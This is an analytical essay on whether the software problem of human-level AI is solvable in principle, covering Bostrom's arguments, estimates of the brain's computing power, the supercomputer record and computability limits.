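# Whether the software problem of artificial intelligence can be solved in principle, and why it is hard to analyse rigorously

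## What the software problem is

The software problem is how to obtain a program that gives a computer human-level intelligence, assuming that the computer is fast enough and has some way to take in information and to act. A computer has human-level intelligence if it can perform the full range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, whether or not it is conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the term in the late 1990s, claimed that the problem can be solved in principle, because human brains already have this intelligence. He also thought it was much harder to estimate rigorously how long people will need to solve it.

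### Programs, brains and neural networks

A computer consists of hardware, the physical machine, and software, the programs the machine runs. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Shannon (1950) described a program as a sequence of elementary "orders" to a machine whose memory is a set of numbered boxes. The order "A 372, 451, 133" makes the machine add the numbers in boxes 372 and 451 and put the sum in box 133. Another type of order compares the numbers in two boxes and uses the result to select the machine's next order, so earlier results can affect what the machine does later. Shannon thought that long lists of such orders would let a general-purpose computer play tolerable chess, and expected similar machines to translate languages and orchestrate melodies.

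An algorithm is the step-by-step method that a program carries out. Many programs can carry out the same algorithm, and some algorithms are short, such as the one for playing Nim. In this game, two players take turns removing matches from any one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can judge a position by writing the number of matches in each pile in binary, one number under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can win. For example, piles of 3, 4 and 5 become 011, 100 and 101. The middle column holds a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of 3. By the time Shannon wrote, somebody had built a machine that played Nim perfectly.

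A problem is computable if some step-by-step procedure solves it, given enough time and memory. It is intractable if it is computable but the time or memory needed grows too fast with the size of the problem for any real computer. Chess illustrates the difference. The rules force every game to end, so a machine could in principle list every possible game, then work backwards to the best first move. Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10¹²⁰ (a one followed by 120 zeros). He wrote that a machine checking a million variations a second would take over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, which is an understatement, since his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a machine a thousand times as fast would get only one pair of moves further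 in the same time.

The brain computes with neurons, cells that send signals to one another, and synapses, the junctions that the signals cross. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) uses round figures of a hundred billion neurons with about five thousand synapses each. Experience changes the strength of the synapses, and much of learning seems to consist of these changes.

An artificial neural network is a program that borrows its structure from the brain. It has many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and these strengths are the network's parameters. They usually start as random numbers. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, then adjusts them little by little so that the network's output improves on examples or earns more reward. Most training relies on backpropagation, a method of computing how each parameter should change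 to reduce the network's error.

### Bostrom's division of the task

An effective artificial intelligence needs hardware, software, and mechanisms for input and output. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, published in *Futures* in 2003, Bostrom (2000) called input and output "trivial" because video cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed. He considered hardware more of a challenge, but one could estimate the brain's processing power and extend the historical growth of computer speed to predict when computers would match it. Bostrom thought it almost certain that they would do so well before 2050.

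Ellen Jenkins, one of five commentators on the article, objected to the remark about input and output, calling it Bostrom's "by far most astounding claim". Jenkins took it to equate signal processing with human experience, which comes with cultural and social frameworks and in which emotion shapes what people perceive and think. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom denied assuming this and pointed out that people with severe sensory or motor deficits can develop normal cognitive faculties through very narrow channels, especially if they have had the deficit since early in life. Computers could already receive far more, including high-resolution video, good stereo sound and infrared images, which humans cannot see unaided.

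This convincingly answers Jenkins's complaint about the quantity of information, but it answers the rest of his complaint less well. A child who can neither see nor hear still has a human brain to learn with, and usually has patient teachers. The example therefore supports only the claim that narrow channels are enough for a system that already learns as well as a brain does. The software must then do most of the work of reproducing whatever emotion and social understanding contribute. Bostrom seems to have accepted this. In his reply, he allows that emotion may play an arbitrarily large part in thinking, since a machine that copied the brain's workings would copy that part too, and he grants that the software problem looks harder than the other two.

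The article makes two claims about software. The first is that "we know that the software problem can be solved in principle." It supports this in one sentence, which says that humans have achieved human-level intelligence, so it is evidently possible. A working example can show that something is possible without a theory of how it works, as a bird shows that heavy things can fly. But the example here is a brain, so to reach a conclusion about programs, Bostrom also needs the premise that a computer could carry out whatever in the brain produces intelligence. The article treats this premise as more or less obvious, stating that there is "no reason" why the brain's algorithms would not work equally well in silicon, though some philosophers think there are reasons.

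The second claim is that the time needed to solve the software problem is "harder to analyse in a rigorous way" than the time needed for the hardware. Computer speed had been measured for half a century and had followed a fairly steady curve that could be extended. Software had no such curve, and it is not obvious what one would plot, because there is no agreed way to measure how complete a partly built mind is. In an August 2000 postscript to the 1998 paper, Bostrom observed that hardware was running somewhat ahead of schedule and that software progress was "more difficult to quantify".

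Bostrom adds in a parenthesis that the difficulty "holds equally" for people who feel confident that artificial intelligence will stay out of reach for an extremely long time, and that without evidence nobody should rule out either alternative. This is fair, since someone who cannot tell how far away artificial intelligence is should not be sure that it is either near or far. The same reasoning limits what Bostrom could conclude, so he asks only that readers take seriously the possibility of having all three ingredients within fifty years.

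### The two routes

Bostrom sketched two ways of getting the software, both of which start from the brain.

The first is to learn the principles on which the brain works and build a machine on the same principles. Neuroscientists would have to find the rules by which experience changes synapses, and the general layout of the brain's networks, but they would not have to explain adult thought. In the 1998 paper, Bostrom called this the bottom-up approach and said that, besides hardware, it requires suitable learning rules, an adequate starting structure and a rich flow of sensory input. He contrasted it with CYC, a huge store of facts and rules of thumb that a team had been entering by hand for over a decade. When first switched on, a bottom-up machine would have a toddler's ability to learn from experience, and somebody would have to educate it.

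The other route copies one particular brain. Bostrom described it as more "science-fiction-like" and took it from researchers in nanotechnology, the proposed technology of building things to atomic precision. Tiny machines would take apart a frozen or vitrified brain and record the position of every neuron and synapse, along with other relevant details. A computer could then use that map, and knowledge of how each type of neuron behaves, to run a fine-grained simulation of the whole network. This route is attractive because it would require no insight into higher-level thinking. Bostrom allowed that there might be other, faster routes that no one had yet thought of.

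### Four questions

To ask whether the software problem has a solution is to ask at least four things, which people often run together:

- Existence: is there a program that would give a computer human-level intelligence?
- Feasibility: can hardware that people are able to build run it?
- Discovery: can people find it?
- Understanding: can they explain how it works?

Bostrom's first claim is about whether a solution exists, and his second is about how long it will take to find. The bottom-up route requires understanding the brain's basic principles, while the other route, copying a brain, could work without anybody knowing how that brain thinks.

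For perfect play at Nim, the answer to all four questions is yes, and the explanation fits in a paragraph. Chess is more instructive because the answers differ. Shannon pointed out that, because chess has no chance or hidden information, every position must be a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if both sides play correctly. Perfect play therefore exists. Shannon called this result "of the nature of an existence theorem", and added that nobody knew a practical way to tell which of the three a given position is.

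A proof of this kind can show that a solution exists without showing how to find it. Suppose that chess allowed a player to pass instead of moving. Then White could always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the position White just faced, so Black cannot force a win either. The proof is valid, but it does not tell White which moves to play during the game.

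Shannon described a perfect program for real chess, which searches to the end of every game and works backwards. No machine can finish that search, and his alternative, a dictionary giving the right move for every position, would need about 10⁴³ entries. This doesn't prove that perfect chess will always be impossible, because a shortcut like the one for Nim would make both the search and the dictionary unnecessary. Shannon doubted that chess has such a shortcut because its rules are so arbitrary and complicated. Nobody had found one by September 2026, when *Elon Musk Is Insisting He Knows More About Chess Than Chess.com* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Musk was still predicting that chess "will be fully solved one day".

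If a chess program only has to beat any human, rather than play perfectly, the obstacle is no longer feasibility but discovering the program. For decades the strongest programs combined fast search with rules for judging positions that experts had refined by hand. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, worked this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a different approach. Its program, AlphaZero, started with random parameters and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, and trained by playing against itself. After four hours it was outperforming Stockfish, a hand-refined program that had won the 2016 computer championship. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish a hundred times without losing a game.

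Finding a program can take far more hardware than running it. AlphaZero played on a single machine with four specialised chips. To find its parameters, the researchers used 5,000 chips to generate practice games and another 64 to adjust the network, more than a thousand times as many chips in total. The four-chip machine could have run the winning program before training began, but the researchers did not yet have the right parameters.

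Strictly speaking, the researchers wrote a program for finding programs. The same design also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, a network that has learned one of these games cannot play another well. Bostrom's toddler machine would likewise need people to supply the learner, which would then have to acquire the rest.

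That leaves understanding. The people who trained AlphaZero had little to help them understand it, because the finished program is a mass of numbers that no one chose. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside it. They tested whether simple formulas could detect a concept, such as king safety, from the network's internal activity, and for many concepts the formulas could. They still described their results as "far from a complete understanding" of the system. Their method also detects only correlations, so it can show that information about king safety is present in the network but not that the network uses it.

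Later researchers have intervened in such networks as well as reading them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, with its usual search switched off. In thousands of puzzles, the right move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, ranked first partway through the network's calculation, but later stages replaced it with a quieter move. When the researchers pushed the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites a narrower finding, that one component of a small chess network had a distinctive role in suppressing aimless knight moves.

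## Estimates of the brain's computing power, and the machines that reached them

Bostrom's forecast of when the hardware would arrive depended on a figure for how fast a computer must be to match a brain. Computers have followed his schedule closely, but the figure is much less certain. Estimates range from about 10¹² to 10²¹ operations a second, a billionfold spread.

Older texts give computing power in "ops" or MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Newer ones mostly use FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. These units are not quite interchangeable, but the differences between them are small compared with those between the estimates.

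### Counting synapses, and scaling up the retina

In 1998 Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second, which he rounded down to 10¹⁷ and treated as operations a second. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher, and might be much lower because the brain seems to be very redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise.

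Bostrom's figure of 100 signals a second now looks far too high. Carlsmith (2020), reviewing such estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, judged it most plausible that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. With those rates, Bostrom's calculation gives between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, rather than on a count of synapses. He chose the retina because computers could already do its job. He described each of the million fibres in the optic nerve as reporting edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion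 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

Both steps are open to question. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement, adapts to changes in lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict its output more accurately may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, though Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers. Scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

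The scaling from retina to brain is no more certain. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled by number of neurons and got 10¹³. The brain is between a thousand and a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so even Moravec's modest figure for the retina could give anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain.

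Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which played about as well as Garry Kasparov, had special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only one thirtieth efficient at chess. I doubt this agreement is much evidence for his figure, because nobody had measured that efficiency. If it were one three-thousandth, the same reasoning would put the brain at about 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

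### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and asked what computing speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. He compared this to estimating how many bricks a bridge would need when the only existing bridge is made of steel. One can work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and that number would be enough. Far fewer might also be enough, because the steel bridge may not be an efficient design.

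The method Carlsmith trusted most adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. A process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends, so a model may leave out the other processes. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and the low firing rates above, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought this would probably also cover learning, and that the brain's other forms of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, would add little because most are slower, less precise or rarer.

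Carlsmith also applied Moravec's functional method to the visual cortex. An image-recognition network needed about 10⁹ operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ a second at the ten pictures a second that people can manage. If the network does a job that occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, and matching human performance would take a hundred times the computation, scaling up from the visual cortex to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith called his inputs here "very made-up".

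Physics may limit the brain's computing power. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every operation erased at least one bit, the brain could do no more than 7 × 10²¹ operations a second. That assumption may be wrong, since in theory a machine can do complicated computations while erasing very little. Carlsmith still thought the computing power required was unlikely to exceed this limit, partly because several of the experts were confident that it doesn't.

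The last method estimates the brain's computing speed from how fast it moves information. Carlsmith gave two examples, neither of which he had checked. A comparison with one graphics chip suggested 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, and one with supercomputers suggested 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. These are his own degrees of belief, and he acknowledged in the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), that little supports them. Neuroscientists cannot record everything that arrives at a neuron's synapses in a living brain, so they cannot check whether a simple model responds as the neuron would. They also do not know what task most circuits perform, so it is hard to say what a model may leave out.

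Better instruments might not be enough. Carlsmith cited an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the methods failed to give a meaningful description of how it processed information. With so little evidence, an expert's estimate depends heavily on where they put the burden of proof. Some assume that a simple model is adequate until someone shows otherwise, while others assume that the biological detail matters until someone shows it doesn't. Carlsmith also suspected that the people he interviewed leaned towards low figures.

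### The price of biological detail

Simulating more of a neuron's biology requires a faster computer. Moravec's total allows only a thousand instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too little to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. Bostrom's 1998 figure allows a million operations per neuron, enough to simulate each neuron separately with a simple model.

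In 2005, a Swiss institute and IBM launched Blue Brain, a project to model the shapes of neurons and the channels in their membranes. They planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in this detail, in real time, on a computer that performed 22.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or about 2.3 billion operations a second for each neuron. In a postscript that October, Bostrom extrapolated to the whole brain and got about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which corresponds to ten billion neurons. With the hundred billion neurons he had used in 1998, the estimate would be 2 × 10²⁰. He expected that success would give "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power that intelligence needs, but the project never simulated a whole human brain.

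An even higher estimate is based on a deep neural network that one group trained to reproduce the behaviour of a single detailed model neuron. Carlsmith noted that running such a network for every neuron in the brain could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Bostrom assumed that simple standardised units could replace real neurons without loss. This may well be right, but nobody has shown it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still listed which biological details a faithful copy needs as a central, unresolved question.

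### The record of the hardware

The table lists the first supercomputer to reach each estimated speed on Linpack, the test used for the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking. Linpack times a computer solving a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, which have about sixteen significant digits.

| Estimate | Operations a second | Per neuron | First supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 10³ | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
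| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴ | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| Bostrom 1998, as he rounded it | 10¹⁷ | 10⁶ | Summit, 2018 |
| Bostrom 1998, exact product | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁶ | Fugaku, 2020 |
| Bostrom 2005, from Blue Brain | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁹ | None by November 2026 |
| A deep network for every neuron | 10²¹ | 10¹⁰ | None by November 2026 |

Bostrom started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, and assumed that speed would double every 12 to 18 months. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008. TOP500 (2005) recorded Blue Gene/L at 1.37 × 10¹⁴ in June 2005. By TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) list, Blue Gene/L had doubled in size and reached 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and it was still the only machine above 10¹⁴.

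Bostrom gave 2015 to 2024 for the upper figure. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak above 10¹⁷ in 2016, but it managed only 0.93 × 10¹⁷ on the test. Summit, in the United States, reached 1.22 × 10¹⁷ in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) list. Bostrom's dates fit the exact product better than the rounded one, since a 12-month doubling time would have brought 10¹⁷ by the end of 2013. Fugaku passed the exact product in 2020, so both figures were reached within his range.

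So both of his main hardware dates held. From 1997 to the arrival of Summit, the top speed doubled about every 15 months, in the middle of the range he assumed. He was somewhat lucky with the later date, since he had warned that the trend had little predictive power beyond about 2012. A shorter-range expectation failed. In 2000 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene would exceed 10¹⁵ around 2005, but in 2005 the machine ran at less than a third of that speed.

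Supercomputers have continued to get faster. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) describe Frontier as the first true exascale machine, one exceeding 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists five such machines, led by China's LineShine at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. LineShine kept first place in November, according to *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

The speeds quoted for AI chips look even more impressive, but they are for an easier kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's Rubin chip, which entered volume production in 2026, performs about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026). On paper, that is fifty times Carlsmith's central figure and half of Bostrom's 10¹⁷. But it is the manufacturer's peak speed for 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values, and it depends on the chip skipping many multiplications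 by zero. Low precision might suit a brain model, since Bostrom allowed only 5 bits per signal, but it means that Rubin's figure is not directly comparable with a Linpack score. LineShine's speed, for example, rises from 2.2 × 10¹⁸ to 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on a test that permits lower precision.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the computers in the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, could draw 946 megawatts. Sharma assumes that 2026 hardware sustains 10¹² low-precision operations per joule, roughly a tenth of what manufacturers quote, to allow for losses. At that rate the site would perform a little under 10²¹ operations a second, about the level of the most demanding estimate in the table. Because the efficiency is assumed rather than measured, the result could easily be several times too high or too low.

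### What AI could do at each threshold

Moravec had a good reason to expect AI programs to become more capable as computers became faster. Robot vision programs could track a white line with 1 MIPS and follow a road with 100 MIPS. By his account, AI researchers had been stuck near 1 MIPS for decades because their budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. Bostrom used this lack of computing power to explain why AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s, and argued that it was about to end.

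When Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴, the trade magazine eWeek reported in *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* that it was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. But nobody had a program that would make it think like one. Bostrom wrote that autumn that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, and in March 2008 that there had still been no major one.

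When Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, AlphaZero had already mastered chess, Go and shogi. Image-recognition networks could sort photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as people, but they still made errors that no person would, such as misclassifying a picture after a change too slight for people to notice. By 2022, when Frontier arrived, language models were writing fluent prose and simple programs. Carlsmith wrote in 2020 that brains can, for example, read a description of a complex software problem and write code to solve it within an hour. By 2026 AI systems could often do this too.

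This record is evidence, though imperfect, against the idea that intelligence appears once computers are fast enough. Moravec predicted that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of humans were available, and Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get equivalent machines. The laboratories did get them, and by 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second, ten times what Moravec had predicted for that price by 2020 or 2030. A laboratory could therefore cheaply buy the computing power he estimated for a brain, but it still lacked the program needed for intelligence.

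### The program determines the hardware

The deeper difficulty is that the computing power a task requires depends on the program used. In chess, no machine can finish an exhaustive search, but AlphaZero needed only four chips. Before anybody had written a good chess program, nobody could have worked out from the rules that four chips were enough. Estimates drawn from the brain have the same weakness, because they measure the computing power used by one way of thinking. People may find a way that needs much less, or only ways that need much more.

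To run a mind on 10¹⁴ operations a second, a programmer must replace each group of about a thousand neurons with something simpler that does the same job. Bostrom conceded that people could do this only after they had created human-level AI, unless they could build these replacements without first building a whole brain. His lower date of 2004 to 2008 was therefore when hardware would suffice for somebody who already understood much of the software.

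His upper figure is more useful here because it depends less on understanding how the brain works. If simple model neurons are enough, a computer with 10¹⁷ operations a second can run a copy of the brain's network even if nobody knows why the network thinks. Sufficient hardware could then exist before people understand the software, and perhaps it already does. But nobody can yet confirm that simple neurons are enough, because that is itself a question about the software.

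### Memory and the movement of data

A computer also has to store the brain's connections and access them quickly. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. Bostrom argued that speed would be the tighter constraint, since each synapse needs perhaps one byte of memory but carries a hundred signals a second. His argument depends on the firing rate that Carlsmith thought too high. At one signal a second the two requirements are about equal, and at lower rates the memory requirement is larger.

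According to Carlsmith, when Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store its synapses and had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors, rather than processing power, now limit simulations on the scale of mammal brains.

The Rubin chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch data from memory. It fetches about 22 terabytes a second, so even if it could hold Moravec's 100 terabytes, it would need four or five seconds to read every synapse once. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it must perform more than 2,000 operations on each byte it fetches. A chip can reuse data in this way when it multiplies large tables of numbers, as today's neural networks do, but not when it runs a model that does a few operations each time a signal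 crosses a synapse.

Supercomputers have the same problem. On HPCG, a test that depends heavily on moving data, TOP500 lists LineShine at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of its Linpack speed. That is still the fastest result in the world, so no supercomputer has yet reached Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ on this test.

### Running a mind and training one

All these estimates concern the computation needed to run a finished mind. Producing the program by training takes additional computation, as it did for AlphaZero. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and had taken about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train. Because training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write, hardware affects whether the software can be found as well as whether it can be run. Some forecasters have used this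 link to estimate when the software will arrive.

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years, which is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second gives a total between 10²² and 10²⁶. Sharma writes that a leading training run draws as much power as a small city for weeks. If that means 100 megawatts for four weeks, then at 10¹² operations per joule the run performs about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. This is about 250 times the brain's thirty-year total at the central estimate, or two to three times the total at the top of the range. At full power, Colossus 2 would perform 10²⁴ operations in less than twenty minutes.

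The 10²⁴ operations cover only the education of Bostrom's toddler machine once somebody has built it, so exceeding that total does not show that computers have done enough work to produce a human mind. A newborn child's brain already has a working structure and learning rules, which the lifetime figure does not count, whereas people must devise both for an artificial network. A data centre could also compress thirty years of experience into twenty minutes only if the learner could take in many parts of it at once.

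## Whether thought can be carried out by a program at all

Every estimate of the brain's computing power assumes that a fast enough computer with the right program could do the brain's work. Bostrom argues for this assumption in one sentence, but the full argument has several steps, and critics have attacked most of them.

### The argument from human brains

Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Human brains produce human-level intelligence.
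2. Brains are physical systems, and whatever in them produces intelligence is physical.
3. A program can compute the relevant physical processes closely enough to preserve the intelligence.
4. Therefore some program would give a computer human-level intelligence.

A simulated brain could perform real intellectual tasks, even though a simulated storm makes nobody wet, because intellectual tasks produce information. If the simulated brain sends its simulated fingers the signals for typing a correct proof, the computer can print the proof, and it will be correct. The software problem is to build a system that performs such tasks, so a simulated brain could solve it even if it only simulated thinking. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) gives the example of a program that composes in the style of Bach. The program really writes music, whether or not the music is good.

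Premise 3 claims only that a program can model what the brain does, so the argument does not require the brain to be a computer. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, explain the difference with the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Most people would say that the governor computes nothing and just moves as its design makes it move, but a program can still model what it does.

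In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind Chalmers gave a bolder version. He argued that the human brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it before long (within centuries), and that if they do, there will be artificial intelligence. He concluded that, "absent defeaters", there will be artificial intelligence before long. He defined a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws, and emulation as simulating the machine's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

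A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. It may be a matter of circumstance, such as a nuclear war, or of motive, as when people lose interest or decide to ban the research. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because his conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that could prevent the outcome. A proof that no program can think, for example, would refute one of his premises rather than count as a defeater. A shortage of resources is harder to classify, and Chalmers admitted that the line between having a capacity in bad circumstances and never having had it is blurry.

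His second premise is far stronger than premise 3 above, because it covers whether people can build and run the emulation as well as whether one is possible. Chalmers supported it partly by claiming that one can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, and partly by appealing to the general progress of science. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed a second century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He also argued from evolution, but that argument bears more on whether people can find the program.

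The third century was a concession to critics who think that the first premise overstates the brain's role in intelligence. Francis Heylighen stressed the role of the body, and Chris Nunn the role of culture. Chalmers replied that an artificial system can have a robot body and live among other intelligent systems, or that people can simulate the surroundings along with the brain. Simulating the surroundings would take more computation, but it would not change the argument.

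### Why a noisy brain does not need infinite precision

The voltage across a neuron's membrane seems to vary continuously, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so every simulation of a neuron involves rounding. This matters if the brain is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its state grow until they become large. If the rounding error of a 64-bit number, about one part in 10¹⁶, keeps doubling, it reaches one part in a hundred after about 47 doublings. A simulation of a chaotic brain would therefore soon diverge from the brain it copied.

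But the brain is not precise either. The channels in a neuron's membrane open and close partly at random, and synapses often fail to pass on a signal. If this noise disturbs the voltage by one part in a hundred, it is about 10¹⁴ times the size of the rounding error, so thought cannot depend on the fifteenth digit of the voltage. People think competently despite the noise, so whatever their intelligence depends on must survive disturbances much larger than those a computer would introduce.

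A programmer can also add random numbers to imitate the noise. The program would still not do exactly what a particular person would have done on a particular afternoon, but neither would that person if the afternoon were repeated with different noise. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) distinguishes emulating a type of system from emulating a particular one. A weather model can produce realistic storms without being able to predict next month's, and the software problem likewise requires emulating only the type of system.

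By this reasoning, a model can leave out the digits below the noise. It is still unclear how much of the biology above the noise the model must include, which is why estimates of the brain's computing power vary so widely.

### What the physical Church–Turing thesis adds

Rounding is harmless only if a program can follow the brain's processes, and some well-defined problems cannot be solved by any program. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved this of the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could do this. Then we could write a program D that runs H on D's own text, stops if H predicts that D will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that D will stop. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

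Turing's proof used an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can work out anything that a step-by-step method can work out. Nobody can prove this, because "step-by-step method" is an informal idea. The evidence for it is that mathematicians have defined computation in many ways, and every general definition so far has turned out to cover the same functions, as Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands recount. An ordinary computer could also compute all of these functions, given enough memory and time.

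The original thesis concerns methods that a person could follow, so it implies nothing about neurons. Its physical form makes the much stronger claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes. If this is true, premise 3 follows from premise 2 without any neuroscience. If it is false, premise 3 may still be true, because the processes that a Turing machine can't simulate might occur in black holes rather than in brains.

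Some results in mathematical physics look like exceptions. Physicists use differential equations to describe change, and Simon mentions work by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who found some whose solutions are not computable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands point out that every known such case relies on some infinity, such as unlimited precision. Mathematicians have shown that some models of nature are undecidable, but nobody has shown that nature itself is. The brain is finite and noisy, so it seems unlikely to contain a real infinity.

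Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands suggest that life and cognition may not be wholly computable, and they warn researchers against mistaking what can be described formally for what is physically real. The warning is fair, since nobody has proved the physical thesis either. But it would become an objection only if somebody identified a process in the brain that no program can simulate.

### From existence to feasibility

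The physical thesis sets no limit on the time or memory a program may need. To describe n quantum particles with two possible states each, a computer generally needs 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a brain contains vastly more than 300 particles. A program that computes a brain from its particles upwards is therefore possible in principle but not practical to run, like a perfect chess program.

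Feasibility also requires that some program can reproduce the relevant processes in less detail, and that a computer people can build can run it at a useful speed. Existing supercomputers probably meet this requirement already if simple model neurons are good enough, but it may well be impossible to meet if the details of individual molecules matter. The brain uses only 20 watts, but a computer doing the same work might need much more. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that a governor run by an algorithm would perform much worse than the original, which works just by spinning.

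The argument also leaves open how anyone would find the program. Igor Aleksander, another critic, objected that people cannot design something cleverer than themselves without complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that brute-force emulation needs little theory, which Bostrom also saw as an advantage of copying a brain. Chalmers added that researchers could develop the theory afterwards by experimenting on the emulation. This is plausible if people can record the right details of a brain, which again depends on what those details are.

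### Minds outside physics

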